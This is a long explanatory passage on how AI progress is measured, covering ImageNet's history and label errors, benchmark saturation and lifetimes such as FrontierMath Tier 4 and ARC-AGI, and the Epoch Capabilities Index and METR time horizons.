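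The trend before AlexNet comes from only two contests, and the organisers changed about a third of the categories between them. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been 31%, the earlier pace would have been about 5 points a year, and AlexNet would have been less than one year ahead. A forecaster in 2011 had almost no data for estimating how much winning error rates usually vary, so any estimate of how surprising AlexNet was relative to the contest's own history is close to guesswork.

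The same result looks smaller when reported as accuracy instead of error. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, a relative increase of 13%, while the number of mistakes fell by 36%.

Which year was the most impressive also depends on the scale. In percentage points, 2012 had nearly twice the improvement of any other year. By share of errors removed, it comes third, behind 2015 and 2014. From 2012 to 2015 the winners removed an average of about 40% of the remaining errors each year, slightly more than AlexNet removed in 2012. On that scale AlexNet began four years of faster progress, whereas in percentage points it looks like one leap followed by smaller steps.

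Part of the later improvement may have come from more people trying. The contest received 29 entries in 2012, 81 in 2013 and 172 in 2016. The best of 172 entries would probably beat the best of 29 even if the typical entry were no better. The move to neural networks clearly mattered more, though.

### What researchers made of it

In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues called 2012 a "turning point" and AlexNet its "undisputed" winner. Li and Deng's 2017 slides are more revealing because they sort the contest's results into expected and unexpected outcomes. They list breakthroughs in object recognition as expected and "Neural Nets are Cool Again!" as the first unexpected outcome.

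The founders say they had hoped for a leap and were surprised by which method produced it. They were speaking five years later, and hindsight could easily have made the leap seem more expected than it was. The other teams' next choices are better evidence. Most entrants used convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. Changing methods takes a research group months of work and means giving up much of its expertise, so researchers must have changed their minds.

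In September 2014 Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford researcher who shared an office with the contest's organisers, tested himself against GoogLeNet, that year's winner. His error rate was 5.1%, and GoogLeNet's was 6.8% on the same photographs. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) predicted that people would soon need "significant effort, expertise, and time" to stay ahead. In February 2015 he added that several systems had beaten his 5.1%, and that he was "astonished to see such rapid progress".

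That result was in line with the existing trend. GoogLeNet had made 43% fewer errors than the previous year's winner. Another six months at the same pace would have brought the error on the full test set from 6.7% to about 5.0%, and in February Microsoft reported 4.94%. Karpathy knew the results well and had said that machines would catch up soon, but he hadn't given a date or a probability. His astonishment therefore doesn't tell us how far off his forecast was, and it isn't evidence that progress had sped up since the summer.

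### The human score

Karpathy's 5.1% error rate became the standard figure for human performance on ImageNet. He labelled the images himself after several failed attempts to get other people to do it. His web page showed each photograph next to all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category. His labmates, who knew the dataset, kept overlooking categories and got 13–15% wrong even when he cut the list to about 100. He then practised on 500 photographs and labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. A second volunteer practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

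An error of 5.1% on 1,500 photographs is only about 77 mistakes, so the margin of error is roughly one percentage point in each direction, even before allowing for differences between people. Microsoft's system was ahead by 0.16 points, but Eckel wrote in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* that it had "eclipsed the abilities of people". ResNet's 3.57% later in 2015 was clearly better than Karpathy's error rate. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as the error of "a trained human" and credits ResNet with being the first to beat it.

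Karpathy objected to treating his result as a single human level. He argued that people make fewer errors when they have more expertise and put in more effort. His impatient labmates had error rates of up to 15%. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit.

When machines matched humans depends on which of these people they are compared with. The contest's winners passed the labmates and the second volunteer in 2013, and Karpathy in 2015. They reached his imagined expert group in 2016 and never reached his limit. AI Impacts counts three years from beginner level in 2012 to superhuman level in 2015. That is a short time to cross the range of human skill, but the top of that range was based on one researcher's results from a week of labelling.

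Humans and programs with similar scores also made different mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of Karpathy's errors to fine distinctions, such as those between the more than 120 breeds of dog in the dataset, and another 24% to not knowing that a category existed. Only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors involved fine distinctions. About a fifth involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and Karpathy made no errors of that kind. Much of what the program gained on him therefore came from telling dog breeds apart and having every category on the list available.

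Five years after ResNet, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues compared people and models more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They spent a year on the comparison, with five trained people who studied a 400-page labelling guide. The team first relabelled 40,000 photographs so that any valid answer would count, since about 20% of them had more than one. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people on this test. On the 590 categories of objects, as opposed to living things, human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best model's.

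The two human comparisons used different scoring rules, so the second doesn't prove the first wrong. Models could be said to have reached human level on ImageNet in 2015 or in 2020, depending on which people they are compared with and which answer key is used.

### New photographs

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent years tuning models on the same ImageNet photographs. The models might have been improving more on ImageNet than at recognising things in general.

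Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs, by following ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could. Models did worse on it than on the original. Shankar and colleagues gave both sets to their human labellers, who did about equally well on the two, so the models' drop doesn't seem to be due to harder photographs. On objects, the human lead over the best model grew from 4% on the original photographs to about 10% on the new ones. Some of what the models had learned evidently didn't carry over even to a close copy of the test.

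ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, was designed to be a harder test. Photographs on the internet tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room, so a program can rely on the usual angle and setting to recognize it. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Models that did well on ImageNet did much worse on these pictures.

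Both test sets also contain labeling errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) looked at photographs on which two very different models gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer differed from the official label. On ImageNet, where they could check against corrected labels, the shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the official label 11.2% of the time. They infer that at least 436 of the 10,000 ImageNetV2 labels are wrong, as are at least 436 labels in the part of ObjectNet that overlaps with ImageNet.

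Bad labels could therefore explain some of the drop in scores, but not all of it on ImageNetV2, because Shankar and colleagues relabelled the photographs in both sets and the models still fell further behind the humans.

### Errors in the answer key

The estimated share of wrong labels has grown each time people have checked more carefully. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues found about 5 in their sample of 1,500, or 0.3%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller later estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* that at least 6% of the 50,000 validation photographs were mislabeled. These photographs are a separate set with public labels, which researchers use for most comparisons. The three used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets and then had online workers check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong.

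Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs from scratch, using seven trained annotators and suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, counting the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show things from several categories, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier relabelling projects. The new figure is higher partly because the team at first labelled every object it could find, even a sock a few dozen pixels wide, and only later decided to label just what a viewer notices at once.

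Most of these errors come from how the project collected its data. Workers saw the results of an internet search for, say, "Border Terrier", and answered yes or no for each picture instead of choosing among 1,000 categories. If the search returned a similar breed and the worker didn't know the difference, the wrong label stayed. In one of Volkov and colleagues' examples, the original label is "Saharan horned viper" but the snake is a sidewinder. They confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

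The 2017 winner could have an error of only 2.25% despite so many wrong labels, partly because a program gets five guesses and can include both the horned viper and the sidewinder. A program can also learn the labellers' habits, since the training photographs were labelled in the same way and probably contain the same kinds of mistake.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues tested whether measured progress on the benchmark had become inflated. They relabeled the validation photographs by having people judge labels suggested by several models. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones. By then, some models also predicted the new labels better than the original labels did.

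Volkov and colleagues found that about 8.6% of the photographs that show something from the 1,000 categories have a wrong original label, so a program that never made a mistake would score at most 91.4% against the original labels. EVA-02, a specialised classifier and the strongest model in their comparison, scores 91.3% against those labels, although it makes more than 4,000 mistakes by the new ones. It can only score that high by repeating many of the original errors. The published figures imply that it gave the same wrong answer as the original label on at least a third of the photographs where that label is wrong. Some of these shared errors are near-misses that would fool most people, but others aren't.

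ImageNet became saturated while its top scores were still statistically distinguishable. In 2017 the winner beat the runner-up by 0.23 percentage points, or about 230 of the 100,000 test photographs, which is too large a gap to be chance on a test that size. But if the test labels are about as bad as the validation labels, some 12,000 of them are wrong, and nobody can say whether the winner was better at recognising objects or at predicting the labels.

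The organisers ended their contest that year and handed its other tasks to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Only three years earlier, Russakovsky and colleagues had judged the dataset "far from saturated", with good reason. Even when they took the best entry for each category, accuracy ranged from 100% on 121 categories to 59% on the hardest.

### What models score and get wrong in 2026

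Researchers kept using ImageNet after the contest ended. According to Volkov and colleagues, top-1 accuracy on the validation photographs is still the figure that researchers in visual recognition report most often. The most capable models are now general-purpose ones that accept both text and pictures, and they score lower on ImageNet than older models built for the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026, gets 72.5% on the original labels, compared with EVA-02's 91.3%.

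Errors in the original labels explain some of that gap. On the new labels, GPT-5.4's score rises by 5 points to 77.6%, while EVA-02's does not change. On photographs that show a single category and were originally mislabelled, GPT-5.4 outperforms EVA-02, classifying 46% correctly compared with 36%.

The testing method can matter more than the labels. A general-purpose model answers in words, and the tester has to decide which category it meant. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tried several ways of doing this on 625 of the categories. The open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43% when they gave it the list of 1,000 names and rejected any answer that didn't match one word for word. It scored 62% when they let it answer freely and matched its answer to the category closest in meaning. That 19-point difference is twice AlexNet's gain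 in 2012. Multiple-choice tests with four options and randomly chosen wrong answers instead make models look much better than they are. Choosing more confusable wrong answers lowers their accuracy by 10–15%.

Many of the remaining mistakes are real. In 2022, *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the mistakes of the best models of the time, which scored about 97% on labels that allowed several answers. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be valid answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

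Some weaknesses from 2014 persist in a milder form. Russakovsky and colleagues noticed that GoogLeNet struggled with toys, drawings and statues, and suspected this would be hard to fix. All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested in 2026 still do worse on such pictures than on others, but the gap is only 2 points for GPT-5.4, compared with nearly 10 for one specialised classifier. GoogLeNet also missed objects that a person would identify by reading a label, whereas GPT-5.4 now scores 9 points above its own average on photographs where text identifies the object.

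The specialised classifiers depend heavily on an object's surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cut each labelled object out of its photograph and tested models on the pieces, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%, while that of Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 fell from 75% to 60%. Many of the pieces were small, and some would be hard for a person too, but the two models were about equally accurate on them despite being 16 points apart on whole photographs.

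General-purpose models are now also helping to correct the labels used to test them. Kisel and colleagues took photographs where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed with their trained annotators, and asked the annotators to review them without knowing the source of each answer. In about half of the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own, and in the rest they kept their original label.

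## How long benchmarks last, and why that is not a rate of progress

A benchmark's lifetime, the time from its launch to its saturation, depends on how people built the test and how developers prepare for it, as well as on how quickly models improve. ImageNet lasted seven years, from its first contest in 2010 to its last in 2017, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted fourteen months. We can't conclude from these lifetimes alone that AI now improves six times as fast.

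### What studies of many benchmarks found

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, observed that models once took decades to pass the estimated human score on a benchmark, but by then routinely did so within a few years. One of their examples is GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Its creators thought the methods of the day could not solve it, but models saturated it within a year.

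Their evidence for the general trend is a graph of popular benchmarks that sets the first model's score at −1 and the human score at 0 for every test. This hides how far behind people the first model was. If people score 90% on two tests, and the first model scored 40% on one and 80% on the other, both tests start at −1 on the graph, although the gap was 50 points on the first and 10 on the second.

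In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from a public database. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For benchmarks with at least five successive records over at least a year, they used an algorithm to sort the 1,079 resulting curves by shape (some benchmarks have several scoring rules, and so several curves). Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then went flat, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden rise. Someone looking halfway through could therefore have wrongly concluded that progress had stopped on more than a fifth of the curves.

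A flat curve can mean saturation or stagnation, but it can also mean that researchers have lost interest and stopped submitting results. Ott and colleagues couldn't separate these causes. Their study is also a poor guide to very short lifetimes because it excluded any benchmark whose record stopped moving within a year of the first result.

In a 2026 study, Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of language benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated by their index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The high share of saturated young benchmarks suggests that benchmark lifetimes are often short, but a snapshot doesn't show when each one saturated.

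The percentages also depend heavily on one setting. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When they used the real number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories.

The study found little benefit from some common remedies for saturation. Tests with hidden questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four tests had hidden questions, and open-ended tests did no better than multiple-choice ones. Tests with more questions were less saturated, so a designer can make a benchmark last longer just by writing more questions.

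### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI

The table shows three recent tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out.

| Test | Early score | Latest score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 |
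| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (November 2026) | 8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | – | 100% (November 2026) | – |

The FrontierMath figures come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the QbitAI journalist henry. The 3% for OpenAI's o3 comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues. The March figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests. The November scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize verified them, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

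The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A perfect model might therefore have scored as little as 62% on the original version. Digital Applied (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% before the corrections and about 72.5% after.

The record on the old version had risen to 31% in January 2026 and then to 38%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version in June. A graph joining these scores would show a large jump in mid-2026, but much of it would come from the repairs to the test.

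Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts. He also said he now found it hard to be surprised. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and don't count towards the score, so Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so the test can't rank models that are this good.

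Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026. The model scored 62.7% under the standard setup, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% under an adapted setup that preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC-AGI-3 therefore lasted about six months under the adapted setup, but had not saturated after eight months under the standard one.

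François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defended a version of the adapted approach in July, in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers, but not software made for the benchmark. That seems reasonable for comparing products, but measuring a trend requires testing early and late models the same way.

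### Two lifetimes from one rate of progress

Suppose the best model's capability rises by 2 units a year on the scale of the S-curve formula. The best model scores 5% on each of two tests when it is introduced, and each test counts as saturated at 95%. The broad test mixes school questions with research problems, so scores climb gradually as models improve, and its α is 0.5. The narrow test, which replaces it six years later, contains only research problems of similar difficulty, and its α is 2.

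| Time since the test's launch | Broad test | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5% | 5% |
| 6 months | 8% | 28% |
| 1 year | 13% | 74% |
| 18 months | 19% | 96% |
| 3 years | 51% | almost 100% |
| 6 years | 96% | almost 100% |

For a score to go from 5% to 95%, capability has to rise by 5.9/α units. That is 11.8 units for the broad test and 2.9 for the narrow one, which take 5.9 years and 1.5 years at 2 units a year. Someone who compared the two lifetimes would think progress had become four times as fast, even though its rate hadn't changed.

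The designers also choose how high the top score is when a test launches. The narrow test would have lasted about 15 months if that score had been 10%, and two and a half years if it had been 0.1%. Both scores are within the range that *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends for new tests.

Real tests differ in the same way. The first three tiers of FrontierMath range from hard undergraduate problems to the kind of research question a new doctoral student meets. Tier 4 contains only problems by professors and postdocs, who based most of them on several weeks of research each, so it is closer to the narrow test.

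Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a much broader test, have risen more slowly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the best score rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026, a period roughly as long as Tier 4 lasted. The two periods only partly overlap, but the same few companies made the leading models in both, and the difference between the benchmarks doesn't mean that those companies were progressing at two different speeds overall.

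### Training towards the test, leaks and spending

Once a benchmark becomes famous, developers can train models on similar problems. The models do get better at these problems, but their scores then rise faster than their abilities elsewhere. Focused effort on one test can raise scores quickly. Entrants in the ARC-AGI-2 competition build systems for that test alone, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Better general methods probably account for part of this rise.

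Kiela and colleagues describe models of the time that scored over 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On the later rounds of a new test of the same skill, those models couldn't get above 50%, and guessing would score about 33%. The new test exaggerates their weakness, because its writers were trying to fool models of that kind. Even so, the scores on the standard tests were a poor guide to how well the models could handle unfamiliar examples.

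Contamination is a different problem. If a test's questions or answers get into the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant software projects in training.

FrontierMath allows an unusually direct check for memorised answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. A model that had memorised the answers should do better on the 28. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant.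 Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise on Tier 4, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect.

GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a Tier 4 problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The rules allow looking up papers, but the problem turned out to be easier than its author believed. Misjudging difficulty in this way shortens a benchmark's life even if models don't improve.

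Developers and testers also let models do more work on each attempt than they used to. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch began letting models read and write ten times as much text per problem, because they were increasingly reaching the old limit. Epoch retested some of the recent models, but the launch score of about 5% dates from before the change, so part of the later rise may have come from letting models work for longer.

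However, a higher score can cost less. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for about $48,000. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000 because it finished the games in fewer moves.

### Whether the failure to build a lasting test is evidence

Defenders of the simple reading can reply that models keep saturating new benchmarks early, even though test designers want them to last and know what happened to the previous ones. Epoch AI once said on its website that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades. On this view, if designers keep making harder tests and models still saturate them early, models must be improving faster than designers expect.

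The saturation of one new test after another is a good argument against the idea that progress has stalled. Leaks and repairs aside, models that had stopped improving wouldn't produce this pattern. Hidden mathematics problems and games without instructions have little in common, so a single flaw in test design is unlikely to explain both results. The pattern is also evidence that many test designers have underestimated the rate of progress.

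When benchmarks repeatedly last less time than their designers expected, that is much stronger evidence that designers underestimate progress than that progress is accelerating. The same is true when a forecaster's predictions are repeatedly too low. If models improve at a constant rate and designers always make the next test harder by the same, insufficient amount, every test will last less time than its designers expected, but exactly as long as the one before.

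Designers also have reasons not to make a test as hard as they can, since developers have little use for a test on which every model scores zero. Harder tests are possible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five models $300 per problem to work on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. On *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test of skills in fields such as chip design and law, the best model scored 12% in November. We can't tell from these scores how long either test will last, since scores on Tier 4 also started low.

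Cost also limits how hard a benchmark can be. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to find out how long its tasks take people, and Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost it at least $8,000. A benchmark may therefore be too easy for new models because its makers couldn't afford a harder one.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* also raises the possibility that a long list of saturated tests is one achievement counted many times, in which case passing them all would not show that a model can do very different work. When the essay appeared, GPT-4 was the leading model, and the tests it passed consisted mostly of tasks that a qualified person could do in a few minutes. Models now solve problems that take specialists days. But most benchmarks still use self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on messier work may be faster or slower.

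To calculate a rate of progress from benchmark lifetimes, we would need to know how much capability each test spans. In the worked example, dividing that span by the lifetime gives about 2 units a year for both tests.

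## Putting many models on one scale: capability indices and time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to rate many models on one scale. It uses a single table of benchmark scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is, how wide a range of ability it covers and how capable each model is. METR's time horizon instead measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it. The index has risen in a roughly straight line and the time horizon exponentially. People therefore tend to describe progress as steady when they cite the index and explosive when they cite the time horizon, although the two measures rank models in largely the same order.

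### Building the Epoch index

Most models have been tested on only a few of the available benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, even after dropping every model with three scores or fewer. A plain average would favour models tested on easy benchmarks.

Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a group of statistical methods from educational testing, assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one big question and use the S-curve formula, here with σ(x) as shorthand for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

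score = σ(α(C − D))

Anyone who knows a benchmark's difficulty, D, and slope, α, can run the formula backwards and turn a score into a capability, C.

Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. A new model has taken only the hard test and scores 73%. Let the easy test's difficulty be 0 and both slopes be 1. The old model's 88% places it 2 units above the easy test, and its 27% places it 1 unit below the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. The new model's 73% places it 1 unit above the hard test, at 4, which is 2 units ahead of the old model. The formula predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy test.

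If the hard test instead has a slope of 2, the old model is half a unit below it and the new model half a unit above it, so the gap between them is 1 unit instead of 2. Their scores alone can't show which slope is right, but a third model's scores on both tests can help. If that model scores 95% on the easy test, its predicted score on the hard test is 49% with a slope of 1 and 71% with a slope of 2.

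With more than a thousand scores, no set of values fits them all exactly. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the upward trend over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption that newer or larger models are better.

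The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

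Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index and notes that Google DeepMind funded the original paper, though Epoch AI has full rights over the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It also compares two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

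One number per model works surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, so an index with more coding tests would rank them higher. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight without adding any questions. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because nearly all their scores so far lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

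### Timing people and testing models

METR starts with people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then try each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

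chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. The equation is the same S-curve as before, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of the task's length as difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores of AI models, whereas METR bases it on measured human times, so the horizon is in units of time and has a true zero.

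The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it depends on the curve's steepness, β. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1, but only 12 minutes if β is 0.6.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, when its estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

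### The doubling time and its revisions

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

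When METR changed its set of tasks, its time-horizon estimates changed for the same models. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend line steeper, so the doubling time depends partly on which tasks are used. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them.

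METR made another correction on 3 March 2026. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which flattened all of them slightly and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

### How much a single horizon can bear

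Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier. Lee thinks this result did much to create an impression of accelerating progress, but points out that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein also described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

Only 31 of METR's tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of them. The times for the other 26 are estimates. For tasks with both an estimate and actual timings, METR calculated that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors that large tend to inflate the best models' time horizons, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. METR's rough correction would lower frontier models' horizons by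 about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

A few tasks can also change the result substantially. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of work.

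The choice of curve also affects the estimates. METR's checks found that if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though better performance shouldn't lower a model's rating. Its actual failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves reduce recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons.

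These problems weaken comparisons between models less than the wide intervals suggest. METR calculates each interval as if it had drawn a fresh set of tasks, but when two models attempt the same tasks, most of the error from the choice of tasks affects both. The ranking of Opus 4.6 above Opus 4.5 is therefore much more certain than either model's estimated time horizon in hours.

The trend is also more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor changes the horizons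 but not the doubling time. The doubling time could be affected if METR's better programmers tended to take on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short relative to brief ones. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

### The top of the range

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours. No task was longer than 30 hours, so METR had too few hard tasks to find out where the model starts to fail.

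The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had exceeded the test's range only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He is right about the remaining room, and METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%. But the 80% horizon varies more with the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does, and it is more affected by mistakes on easy tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

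*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's response to the ceiling, presented new evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

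### Test tasks and real work

The weakness on judgement relates to an older criticism of METR's original tasks. They are all scored automatically, and none involves dealing with other people or agents. Few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise a mistake. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, takes this list from METR itself and argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample.

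METR accepts much of the first point. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic checks score it. It compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. On tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers, who knew the code, were about ten times as fast as the outsiders, a result that Gregory Lewis (2026) cites in *General capability*.

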